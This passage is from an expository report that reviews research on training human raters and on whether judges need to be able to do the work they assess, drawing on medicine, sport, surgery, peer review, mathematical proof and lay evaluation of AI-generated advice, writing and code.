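5. The trainer reveals the target score for each dimension and explains the reasons for it.

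In one set of experiments, 302 American undergraduates took this session and 169 took a general class of the same length on assessing performance. All then rated two 15-minute videos, one of a strong manager and one of a weak one. Both groups gave the strong manager similar scores, but the students from the general class were more generous to the weak manager on five of the six scores. The difference between the two managers accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' scores and 34% in the other group's.

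Training therefore seems to have helped mainly with recognising poor work, which is what a person checking AI output most needs to do. But the study used only two videos, so something else about the weak manager, such as age or appearance, might explain the result. The general class had no practice video, so practice alone may also explain it.

### How much accuracy improves

Two meta-analyses have measured how much frame-of-reference training improves accuracy on average. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found a gain of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a gain of 0.50. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, the drop may come from differences in sample size, the number of results and how researchers measured accuracy.

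If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.83 means a randomly chosen trained rater is more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 72% of the time. With a gain of 0.50, the figure is 64%, and with no gain it is 50%.

Neither figure shows whether trained raters are accurate enough to rely on. If untrained raters miss the target by an average of one point on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation between raters is 0.3 points, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations only reduces the average miss to 0.85 points.

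Training also improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. If experts score three managers 2, 3 and 4 for leadership, a rater who gives them 3, 4 and 5 is too generous every time but ranks them correctly. A rater who gives all three a 3 is closer to the experts' scores on average but doesn't distinguish between the managers. Borman's differential accuracy, a common measure, uses the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores on each dimension, so the first rater would get a perfect score.

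Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in differential accuracy and behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what people did. Raters with good differential accuracy could help a developer choose the better of two AI answers, but they might still be too lenient to decide whether either is good enough to use.

### Practice, feedback and content

Frame-of-reference training combines several activities, and most studies test them all together. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested them separately and used a stricter control group than earlier studies had. Raters became more accurate through repeated practice ratings, and improved further when they received feedback on those ratings. The training content increased agreement among raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

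This result fits the essay-scoring experiment in which recruits spent less than five minutes on the scoring guide and then practised on 20 essays with known scores. It suggests that a developer with an hour to train raters should spend most of it on practice with feedback. But explanations take less work to prepare than practice items, which each need a reference score.

### Agreement on the wrong standard

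Raters can come to agree with each other without becoming more accurate. This is a particular danger for developers who average several raters' scores, because averaging doesn't remove errors the raters share.

The table shows a made-up example. Before training, each rater's score is typically off by one point, and the errors are independent. Training halves these individual errors but also teaches everyone to score half a point too high.

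| Typical error, in points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shared error | 0 | 0.5 |
| One rater's total error | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Error in the average of nine raters | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A rater's total error is the square root of the sum of the squared individual error and the squared shared error. Averaging nine raters divides the individual error by three but leaves the shared error unchanged. By raising the shared error, training has made the panel less accurate even though each rater is more accurate.

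The shared error could come from the people who set the target scores. Three graduate students, with an average of three years' experience as assessors, set the scores for the two videos of managers. They rated the videos separately and then agreed on final scores. If experts like these are wrong in the same way about both practice items and test items, trainees who copy the mistake will appear to become more accurate. Most studies of rater training can't detect this, because they measure accuracy only against the experts' scores.

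### Doctors judging trainee doctors

Medicine is a harder test for rater training because the raters are usually specialists with their own views about good work. Senior doctors watch trainees with patients and score them, often on a short form called the mini-CEX, which covers skills such as interviewing and physical examination. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing trainees, explains that assessors notice different parts of the same encounter and apply standards from their own training and practice. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011) found that assessors also differ in how they convert their judgements into scores.

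Assessors' own skill seems to affect how strict they are. In *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (Kogan, Conforti and colleagues, 2010), 44 doctors who teach internal medicine saw eight actors playing patients and then rated four videos of trainees. Doctors who were better at taking a patient's history gave trainees lower scores for interviewing. The correlation was −0.55, so this skill accounted for about 30% of the variation in those scores. Experience made no detectable difference.

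Doctors may judge interviews against their own practice, so better interviewers would rate the same interview lower. But the published results are about how strict the doctors were, and a strict assessor can be less accurate than a lenient one.

Training for such assessors has had mixed results in trials. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies. None of the four on technical skills, such as suturing, showed a clear benefit, and only four of the other ten did. Many were too small to rule out a useful effect. In one study of 44 surgeons, accuracy was 88% after an intensive course and 80% after a shortened one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

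The only study that Vergis and colleagues considered high quality was one of the successes. In 2004, Holmboe and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to a four-day course that included frame-of-reference training, or to no course. According to the review, the course increased agreement between assessors, and the effect lasted eight months. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same trial as evidence that training can make assessors more severe. Both descriptions could be right, since assessors who all become stricter may also agree more often.

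A later trial at an American academic medical centre found no benefit to agreement or accuracy from a workshop that combined frame-of-reference training with three other types. The trial randomly assigned 31 doctors to take the workshop either immediately or after a final test four weeks later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained doctors went from 0.40 to 0.43, while those still waiting went from 0.43 to 0.53. Confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 6 among everyone who eventually attended, so confidence alone would have been a misleading measure of whether the workshop worked.

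Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment Narrative Comments*, tried a longer programme, an in-person session followed by spaced online lessons. Of the 94 doctors in the trial, 77 finished. They watched ten scripted videos and judged how much supervision each trainee would need in future. Trained doctors were right 58.1% of the time and untrained doctors 49.7%, a gain of less than one video in ten.

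The doctors also wrote comments on what they saw. Trained doctors made an average of 6.14 accurate observations and 3.53 inaccurate ones, while untrained doctors made 4.33 and 2.41. The share of accurate observations was therefore about the same in both groups, at 63% and 64%. A developer who used the trained doctors' comments to correct an AI system would get more criticism, both useful and mistaken.

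### Benefits near the pass mark

Training may help most with borderline work. In *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (2026), Yeates and colleagues tested a 35-minute training session in a study of 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools. The trained examiners watched an excellent and a borderline performance of the task they were about to mark, and discussed an expert panel's scores. They were no more accurate overall than examiners who had no session, but they scored a borderline performance more accurately. The session also brought the most extreme examiners closer to the rest.

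An examiner needs little training to pass an excellent student, but near the pass mark a small error can change the result. The same may be true of AI output, so a developer could train raters on items that fall just above or just below the acceptable standard. But experts are most likely to disagree about these items, so good reference scores for them will be harder to obtain.

In other studies, training only made examiners stricter. Thampy and colleagues describe a trial in which 21 doctors, some of whom had attended a 90-minute workshop, marked videos of 242 medical students. The trained doctors gave lower scores but were no more accurate. In a three-day programme in Tanzania, raters often scored excellent performances as average. Evaluators who became stricter in this way would have a higher false alarm rate when judging AI output.

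### Why training works for some raters

Students in management experiments usually have no firm standard to give up, whereas doctors may have spent decades forming theirs. Thampy and colleagues note that training may influence experienced assessors less, especially when the official standard conflicts with their own. In interviews, some examiners said they had dismissed an expert panel's score because they found the panel's reasons unconvincing. In some such cases, the examiner may be right and the panel wrong.

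But clinical experience doesn't always prevent people from learning. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) studied 36 physical therapists with five to 20 years of experience who had never marked this kind of exam. One group took two 90-minute online sessions, and the other only studied the scoring guide. The table shows their agreement with the correct scores, measured by a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

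| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, low score at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Untrained, low score at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, high score at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, high score at the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Only the therapists who started with low scores benefited. Three hours of training brought them up to the level of those who started with high scores, and neither group went much beyond it. The untrained group improved less and soon fell back, so the training probably explains some of the gain, though people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. Only 11 therapists started with high scores, so the study could easily have missed a small gain among them.

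The type of work matters too. These therapists used a detailed list of criteria to mark a test of muscle strength. Thampy and colleagues mention another study in which training improved the marking of a physical examination but not of communication skills, where several approaches may be equally good. The researchers who chose the manager videos also looked for clear examples of good and bad behaviour, which real work may not provide. The type of work can't explain all the results, since suturing is also a concrete task and the studies of it found no clear benefit from training.

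Differences between control groups also make the results harder to interpret. When Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several courses, observational accuracy improved from one test to the next regardless of which training people had received. If a study tested only trained people, before and after a course, this improvement would look like an effect of the course.

### How long the gains last

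In many studies outside medicine, researchers train students, show them a few videos and test them immediately. There is less evidence on whether the effects last. Watari and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters kept their accuracy for two weeks after two 45-minute sessions. Among the studies of clinical exams that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, one found no improvement after four days and another found none after two months, while two reported gains at one month.

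Those two studies are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, nine dental examiners rescored the same two videos at the end of a month-long course, so they were tested at the end of training, not a month after it. In the other, the study of physical therapists, the one-month test used three videos that the therapists had already seen, and the trained group had discussed two of them during the course. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also tested people after a month, but used the same scenes in a different order.

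These designs can't separate a lasting ability to judge from memory of particular cases. The eight-month effect in Holmboe's trial is more encouraging, but it followed a four-day course. Refresher sessions might help the effects of shorter courses last, and many institutions require them, but none of the 20 studies in the review by Thampy and colleagues tested one.

### Whether training carries over to new tasks

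Most of the studies in that review trained examiners on the same task they were about to mark, so even a successful result gives little evidence of whether the training transfers to other tasks. In two small experiments, with 58 students and 45 working adults, training materials that weren't specific to one organisation did improve accuracy. Both tested workplace ratings, where the change of subject was much smaller than moving from contract law to tax law.

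People who judge AI output can reread a memo, which gives them an advantage over clinical examiners, who can't ask a student to repeat an examination. But they may have to judge many more kinds of work. If each kind needed its own 35-minute training session, a rater who read six memos an hour and saw only ten of each kind would spend 35 minutes training for every 100 minutes of judging. With 1,000 memos of each kind, the same session would add about 0.35% to the rater's judging time.

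## Must a judge be able to do the work?

Most judges in the studies of marking and rater training could have done the work they judged, at least passably. If judges always need this ability, nobody can become a competent judge before learning to do the work competently, and training judges separately saves no time.

Some sports federations require judges to have been successful competitors. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that German dressage judges must first have won medals as riders, and that French judo has similar requirements. One theory behind such rules is that people perceive a movement partly through the same mental processes they use to make it. If so, a gymnast who has felt a handstand go wrong might notice a fault that a spectator misses. Something similar may happen in intellectual work. A lawyer reading a memo may partly rebuild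 its argument in her own mind, and so notice a step she would never have taken.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue instead that a person can come to understand a field by talking with its specialists for long enough, without learning to practise it. They call this ability interactional expertise, and contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. The manager of an engineering project, for example, may have to choose between two designs that she could not have produced herself.

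### A sociologist among physicists

Collins tested the idea on himself. Since 1972 he had been interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. One of the physicists wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then tried to tell which answers were his. Collins (2016) reports in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell and the other two thought he was the physicist.

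Sounding like a specialist doesn't prove that a person can judge specialists' work. About a decade later, Collins ran a second test that measured both abilities. Several groups answered eight new questions, and several groups marked each answer from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 points ("knows GW physics"). The table shows the average totals out of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
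|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave their fellow specialists eight points more than they gave the astronomers. Collins, who had no physics degree, scored the two groups ten points apart. The social scientists with no connection to the field scored them only two points apart and could hardly tell anyone apart.

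General training in physics did not make up for missing the conversations. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One, like the specialists, gave the gravitational-wave physicists much higher marks than the astronomers, but also gave Collins marks as low as the astronomers'. The other gave everyone between 17 and 19 points. A developer who hires a physicist to judge AI output across all of physics may therefore get verdicts little better than a layperson's on some questions.

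Collins's own marking had errors too. He gave the specialists 23 points where their colleagues gave them 27, partly because he was sure they had wrongly answered a question about why a future detector should be underground. His own answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since learned that tremors in the ground disturb a detector more than changes in the air do. He had stopped going to most of the meetings, and he could not tell from the specialists' answers that his knowledge was out of date.

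The second test had only a handful of people in each group, and Collins is one unusually committed outsider. He is still a clear example of someone who could judge work he could not do. But his case doesn't show that people can learn to do this quickly, since he needed about a decade of close contact, roughly as long as it takes to train a physicist. Collins says that interactional expertise takes a long time to acquire.

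Some of what Collins learned would also be useless for judging AI output. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming new evidence for gravitational waves. To an outsider it looked like work that could win a Nobel prize. When Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because the physicists no longer trusted Weber. Specialists often judge a claim partly by who makes it, which doesn't help when the same AI system writes both sound and flawed papers.

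### Players, spectators and referees

Sport allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can find people who have watched a skill for years without practising it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of free throws to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. Each video stopped at one of ten points, the earliest less than half a second into the throw. Viewers then said whether the ball would go in, or that they didn't know.

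| Group | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week but gave barely more correct answers than the novices. They also gave more wrong answers, though with ten people in each group that difference could be due to chance. The players did better even on videos that stopped before the ball left the hand, so they seem to have read the shooter's body movements.

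However, the coaches had played basketball until about nine years earlier on average, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of playing from the effect of watching. The coaches and journalists were also about nine years older than the players. A larger experiment, reported in Li and Feng (2020), *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, found a different pattern. It tested 58 college and recreational players and 30 non-athletes, and the players were more accurate only once the ball was falling towards the basket. If players could read the shooter's body, they should have had an advantage earlier.

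Predicting a shot also differs from judging the quality of a performance, as gymnastics judges do. Pizzera describes an experiment in which judges scored videos of a single gymnastics skill, and experts set the correct scores using slow motion. Judges who could perform the skill were more accurate. This ability explained 26% of the variance in judging, and adding years of judging experience did not improve the prediction. But the judges had not been randomly assigned to learn the skill, and those who could still do it may have differed in other ways, such as age. *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, a later study of vaulting, found no such advantage. Judges with a higher licence did better, whether or not they could do the vault.

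In *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas compared experience of judging a handspring vault with experience of doing one. They recruited 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do the vault and 23 sports students who could do it but had never judged. Everyone saw three example vaults with their typical scores, then scored 20 more on a scale from 0 to 8. The session took about 25 minutes.

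The two groups ranked the vaults in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87, though the students scored them about one point lower. The groups seem to have relied on different cues. The judges' scores followed specific measurements of the kind the official guidelines tell them to watch, while the students' scores followed the overall shape of the movement. The experiment had no independent correct score, so we can't tell which group was more accurate. It also didn't include people who could neither do the vault nor judge it. They might have ranked the vaults in much the same order after seeing the three examples.

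Other studies in Pizzera's review did include such people. In one, referees and skilled footballers were best at telling real fouls from dives, while wheelchair users who were football fans did no better than novices. In another, pole-vaulters with no training as judges spotted rule violations about as accurately as pole-vaulting judges, and spectators did worse than both. Watching as a fan seems to teach people little about judging. Unlike a trainee judge, a fan doesn't have to commit to a verdict on each case or find out whether it was right.

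Only one of the studies tried to teach the practical skill. Footballers practised faked fouls for six weeks, while a second group watched them and a third did neither. The players who had practised were no better at spotting fakes straight afterwards, but did better on a later test. If that delayed gain is real, learning to do the work can help a judge, though six weeks of physical practice is a lot for learning to recognise one kind of deception.

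### What crowds see in recorded surgery

Some of the most optimistic results for judges who can't do the work come from surgery. Surgeons have little time to watch recordings of their trainees, so researchers asked whether anonymous internet users could score the recordings instead. Chen, White and colleagues (2014) tested a website for this purpose in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*. *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)* compares surgeons with recruits from Mechanical Turk and Facebook. In one later study, *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skill*, 49 surgeons performed two basic tasks with a surgical robot, and 30 crowd workers and three experts scored each video.

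In several of these early studies, crowds consistently picked out the best and worst performers. But Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* that the studies used simple exercises, such as moving pegs, and compared surgeons with very different skill levels. People without surgical training can easily see mistakes like repeatedly dropping pegs.

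Olsen and colleagues gave laypeople a harder task. Five novices who had never performed a robotic operation, five surgeons experienced in other robotic operations and five specialists each carried out three parts of a simulated prostate removal. The 149 laypeople read an explanation of the procedure and the scoring scale, then scored ten five-minute videos each. They could tell the novices from the specialists on only one of the three parts. When asked whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them, they said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the specialists'.

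Two experienced surgeons did tell the novices from the specialists, but they had also practised scoring together and discussed their disagreements. The laypeople had no practice with feedback, so the study can't show how much training would have narrowed the gap between the two groups of judges. With only five surgeons at each level, it could also have missed moderate differences in the laypeople's scores.

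Real operations seem to be at least as hard for a crowd to judge. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) cut recordings of eight operations to remove part of the oesophagus into 64 clips. More than 30 crowd workers and two experts scored each clip for general skills such as efficiency and handling of tissue. The crowd first watched a training video and finished scoring in less than two days. The experts took three and a half months, though they also watched the full operations.

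Both groups gave the clips an average score of 14.34, but the crowd gave nearly every clip a middling score. The crowd's scores for individual clips ranged only from 12.8 to 15.6, while the experts' ranged from 7.5 to 19.5. A developer who compared only the averages would have missed this difference and concluded that the crowd was as good as the experts.

The same experts also scored each full operation on a detailed scale made for that procedure. These detailed scores correlated at 0.76 with the experts' general scores and at 0.19 with the crowd's. The comparison favours the experts because they gave the detailed scores too, and eight operations are too few to estimate either correlation well. However, *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed*, a study of 30 kidney stone operations, also cast doubt on the crowd's scores, which did not rise with the trainees'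 experience.

A larger crowd won't help if its members all lack the same knowledge. If none of them knows which layer of tissue the surgeon should be cutting, averaging a thousand scores won't reveal it.

### Students as scientific reviewers

Large scientific conferences are short of judges, much as AI developers are. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for new reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) among master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates of five leading American universities. Each candidate reviewed one unpublished paper. The researchers, usually with help from the reviewed paper's authors, picked the best 52 of the 134 candidates. Only 12% of those 52 had enough experience to apply through the conference's ordinary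 route.

The recruits then joined more than 3,000 regular reviewers. A senior researcher answered their questions, and they received examples and corrections to common mistakes, such as criticising the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 recruits took about half the effort that one senior reviewer spends overseeing around 20 papers.

Senior reviewers, who did not know who was in the experiment, scored each review 1 (below expectations), 2 (met expectations) or 3 (exceeded expectations). The recruits averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers 2.08. Even the regular reviewers whom the organisers had invited individually, mostly for their experience, averaged 2.11.

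The recruits had some advantages. They reviewed three papers each, against an average of 5.4, and the papers matched their interests and expertise better. They also wrote reviews that were two thirds longer, which may have impressed the senior reviewers whether or not the extra comments were correct. Nobody planted errors in the papers, so the experiment measured how good the reviews seemed to experienced readers rather than how many flaws the reviewers caught. It also can't separate the effect of mentoring from that of choosing the best 39% of candidates.

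The experiment suggests that seniority matters less than conference organisers tend to assume. But it provides little evidence about people who can't do the work, because the recruits were training to be researchers and 77% of them had already published. They had studied machine learning for years, and then needed only one trial review and a little guidance to judge other people's papers.

### Finding the gap in a proof

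Mathematical proof is a good test of whether judging needs a producer's knowledge, because a step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Consider this argument that if the square of a whole number *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3 too:

1. Suppose that *n*² is a multiple of 3. Then *n*² = 3*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. So *n* × *n* = 3 × *k*.
3. The right-hand side is a multiple of 3, so *n* × *n* is a multiple of 3, and therefore *n* is a multiple of 3.

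The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the argument is not a proof. A reader can see the problem by replacing every 3 with a 4. The new argument reads just as well, but its conclusion is false, because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. The last step must therefore depend on some property of 3 that the argument leaves out.

The missing fact is that 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product of two whole numbers must divide at least one of them. Since both numbers here are *n*, 3 must divide *n*. 4 isn't prime, so it can divide 6 × 6 without dividing 6, because each 6 has a factor of 2.

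To find this gap, a checker must know that a true conclusion doesn't make an argument valid. Otherwise she may test a few numbers, find that the claim holds, and accept the argument. She must also notice that the second half of step 3 needs a reason, and she must either know the fact about primes or be able to invent a test such as replacing 3 with 4. Inventing such a test is a small part of what mathematicians do when they write proofs, but finding a difficult proof requires much more.

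In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight American undergraduates four student-written arguments for this same theorem. Only one was a proof. One of the others had a gap like the one above, and another proved the converse, that if *n* is a multiple of 3 then *n*² is too. The undergraduates were near the start of an introductory course on proof. At first, 46% of their verdicts were correct, about the rate expected from guessing.

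The researchers then asked the students to reread and discuss the arguments, without teaching them how to find the errors. By the end, 81% of the verdicts were correct, though a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%, because three of the four arguments were flawed. The students evidently knew more than they had used on the first reading, but some of the improvement may have come from growing suspicion, since repeated questions about an argument can suggest that something is wrong with it.

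Experts read proofs differently from novices. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of research mathematicians and first-year undergraduates as they decided whether short arguments were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason one line followed from another. In the example above, the formulas are all correct and the error is in the words "and therefore".

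The mathematicians also disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid, even though the arguments were short and elementary. An argument can leave out a fact so familiar that a mathematician supplies it without noticing, or considers it too obvious to state. Whether the example above contains an error or merely an omission depends partly on who wrote it. A professor can probably take the fact about primes for granted, but a student may not know that the step needs it. If an AI system wrote the argument, nobody can be sure whether it left the fact out as obvious or missed it. A computer proof checker would reject the argument without the missing fact either way, but most expert work isn't in a form that a computer can check.

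Some of the mathematicians' reading habits are quick to teach. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, gave undergraduates a short booklet they could study alone. The students were to stop after each line of a proof and explain to themselves how it followed from earlier lines or from things they already knew, rather than just reword the line or tell themselves they understood it.

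Students who studied the booklet gave better explanations and scored higher on a test of how well they understood a proof. They also moved their eyes between lines more often, as the mathematicians had. In a further experiment, the training worked in an ordinary lecture, and students still benefited about three weeks later.

The tests measured how well students understood correct proofs, but spotting errors in flawed proofs may require more than that understanding. At step 3, a student with this training would probably ask why *n* must be a multiple of 3. If she knows about primes, she can see what is missing. Otherwise, she may still flag the step as unexplained, but she will also flag sound steps whose reasons she doesn't know. A short lesson in asking the right question could therefore raise both a newcomer's hit rate and her false alarm rate.

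### Which tasks need a producer's knowledge

Judges need the least knowledge when the work's faults are visible in its execution. A crowd can see a surgeon fumble with pegs, and an untrained person can see that an AI-written web page doesn't load or that its buttons overlap. Newcomers can probably judge such work within minutes if the differences in quality are large. They are likely to struggle with smaller differences between competent performers, as the laypeople did with the prostate operations.

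A person can judge whether work meets a written standard without being able to do the work, as the licensed gymnastics judges did. Those judges had an average of eight years' judging experience, but the exam-marking studies suggest that newcomers who understand the material can apply a good guide after hours or days of practice. Someone with no legal training could learn to check that every case cited in a legal memo exists and that every quotation matches its source, but she could not tell from those checks whether the cases support the argument.

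Inferences that depend on background knowledge are the hardest to judge without training in how to do the work, but even for these, the judge doesn't have to be able to produce the whole work. One fact about prime numbers is enough to explain the gap in the proof, and a teacher could explain that fact in five minutes. But the judge has to know it before reading the proof, and the next proof will depend on different facts.

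Suppose each legal memo relies on ten pieces of background knowledge, drawn at random from everything that lawyers in the field know. A newcomer who knows half of it can fully check only about one memo in 1,000, because she must know all ten pieces. Someone who knows 90% can fully check 35% of the memos, and someone who knows 99% can check 90%. Real memos mostly draw on the same common rules, so a newcomer would do better on routine work. On unusual memos, she would need to know nearly as much law as the people who could have written them.

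## How well do people without the expertise judge AI answers?

Studies of exam scripts and surgical videos are only indirect evidence of how a newcomer would judge an AI system's legal memo or medical advice. Fewer studies have tested people on AI output itself. Most of these tested people once, without training, so they mainly show how large a gap training would have to close.

### Medical and legal advice

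People without medical training can recognise some bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read a chatbot's advice about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever, and judged whether it was accurate. On average, 14% of people wrongly disagreed with each of the ten accurate pieces of advice. The share who rightly disagreed with inaccurate advice varied widely by case. It was 42% for one piece about chest pain, 58% for one about a rash, and 77% for the piece that people rejected most often.

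*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less discerning. Four physicians rated 150 AI answers to questions from an online health service, and their combined ratings put 44% in a low-accuracy group. About 100 members of the public then each rated ten answers, some from doctors and some from the AI system, without knowing the source. They considered the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow them. But the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had called "maybe" accurate, so some may have been sound. The answers also averaged fewer than 50 words, which gave people little to check.

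*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model used more complex language, which may have made it sound more expert. Willingness to act measures how persuasive the advice was, but it doesn't show whether people judged it well, because the model's advice may have been better.

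Choosing the better of two answers can be much easier than finding the errors in either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, ranked as beginner, advanced and expert, compared how physicians and a chatbot answered 70 questions about drug treatment.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in physician's answer | Found factual errors in chatbot's answer |
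|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 99% | 6% | 46% |
| Advanced | 97% | 7% | 33% |
| Expert | 100% | 17% | 56% |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better (0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa), but much less about which answers contained errors (0.49). A developer who only needed to know which source was better could have hired the beginner, but one who wanted to correct the chatbot's mistakes would have received quite different lists from the three evaluators. The expert may have caught errors that the others missed, or may have been stricter, since the expert also faulted the physicians' answers more often than the others did.

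### Writing, translation and emotional support

Trained and untrained readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short excerpts. In each pair, a trained writer and an AI model imitated the same famous author. The readers did not know which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the AI excerpt for its writing quality. The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.

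| AI system | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Model further trained on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The gap between specialists and the public shrank from 30 percentage points to 12 when the AI writing improved, and both groups then preferred the AI excerpts. This suggests that the two groups may differ less about strong work than about mediocre work.

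The general readers also hardly agreed with each other. For the first row, the kappa for writing quality was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained ones. But agreement among trained readers doesn't prove they were right. They had written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured writing similar to their own.

Averaging untrained judges' ratings can make up for some of their disagreement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of emotional support from AI systems. On how well a reply soothed the user, two experts agreed at 0.80, while pairs of lay raters agreed at only 0.27 on a closely related scale. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, so lay raters noticed some of what the experts noticed, but their individual ratings were very noisy. Even the experts agreed at only 0.40 on how far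 a reply endorsed the user.

Evidence from translation hints that evaluators may need training in evaluation as well as knowledge of the language. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people scored 50 machine translations from English into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. Agreement between a linguist and a researcher who was a native speaker had a kappa of 0.67. Agreement between the linguist and another native speaker, who had no training in evaluation, had a kappa of only 0.13 on whether the translation kept the meaning and 0.11 on whether it read naturally.

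The untrained person in the Kokborok comparison spoke the language, so the low agreement may be more because they used the five-point scale differently than because they misunderstood the translations. If so, a short session with examples might fix much of the disagreement. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes such a session for 35 professional translators and 82 other assessors of English–Russian translation, who reviewed scored examples and discussed difficult cases before they began. However, the Kokborok comparison included only one untrained person, who may not have been typical.

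### Data analysis and code

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a television company's sales, explained in plain language. None had worked in programming or data science. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

They still didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI system was supposed to find the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, even though they are a familiar part of marketing.

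The participants were better at criticising what an analysis contained than at noticing what it left out. They also raised false alarms. One objected that a model should be tested on more data than it is trained on, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu did not give the same task to data scientists, so their study can't show how much better specialists would have done.

Even specialists can judge AI answers poorly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers saw short programs with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. Logic determines whether an assertion is correct,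 so the reference standard did not depend on anyone's opinion.

The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted their accuracy.

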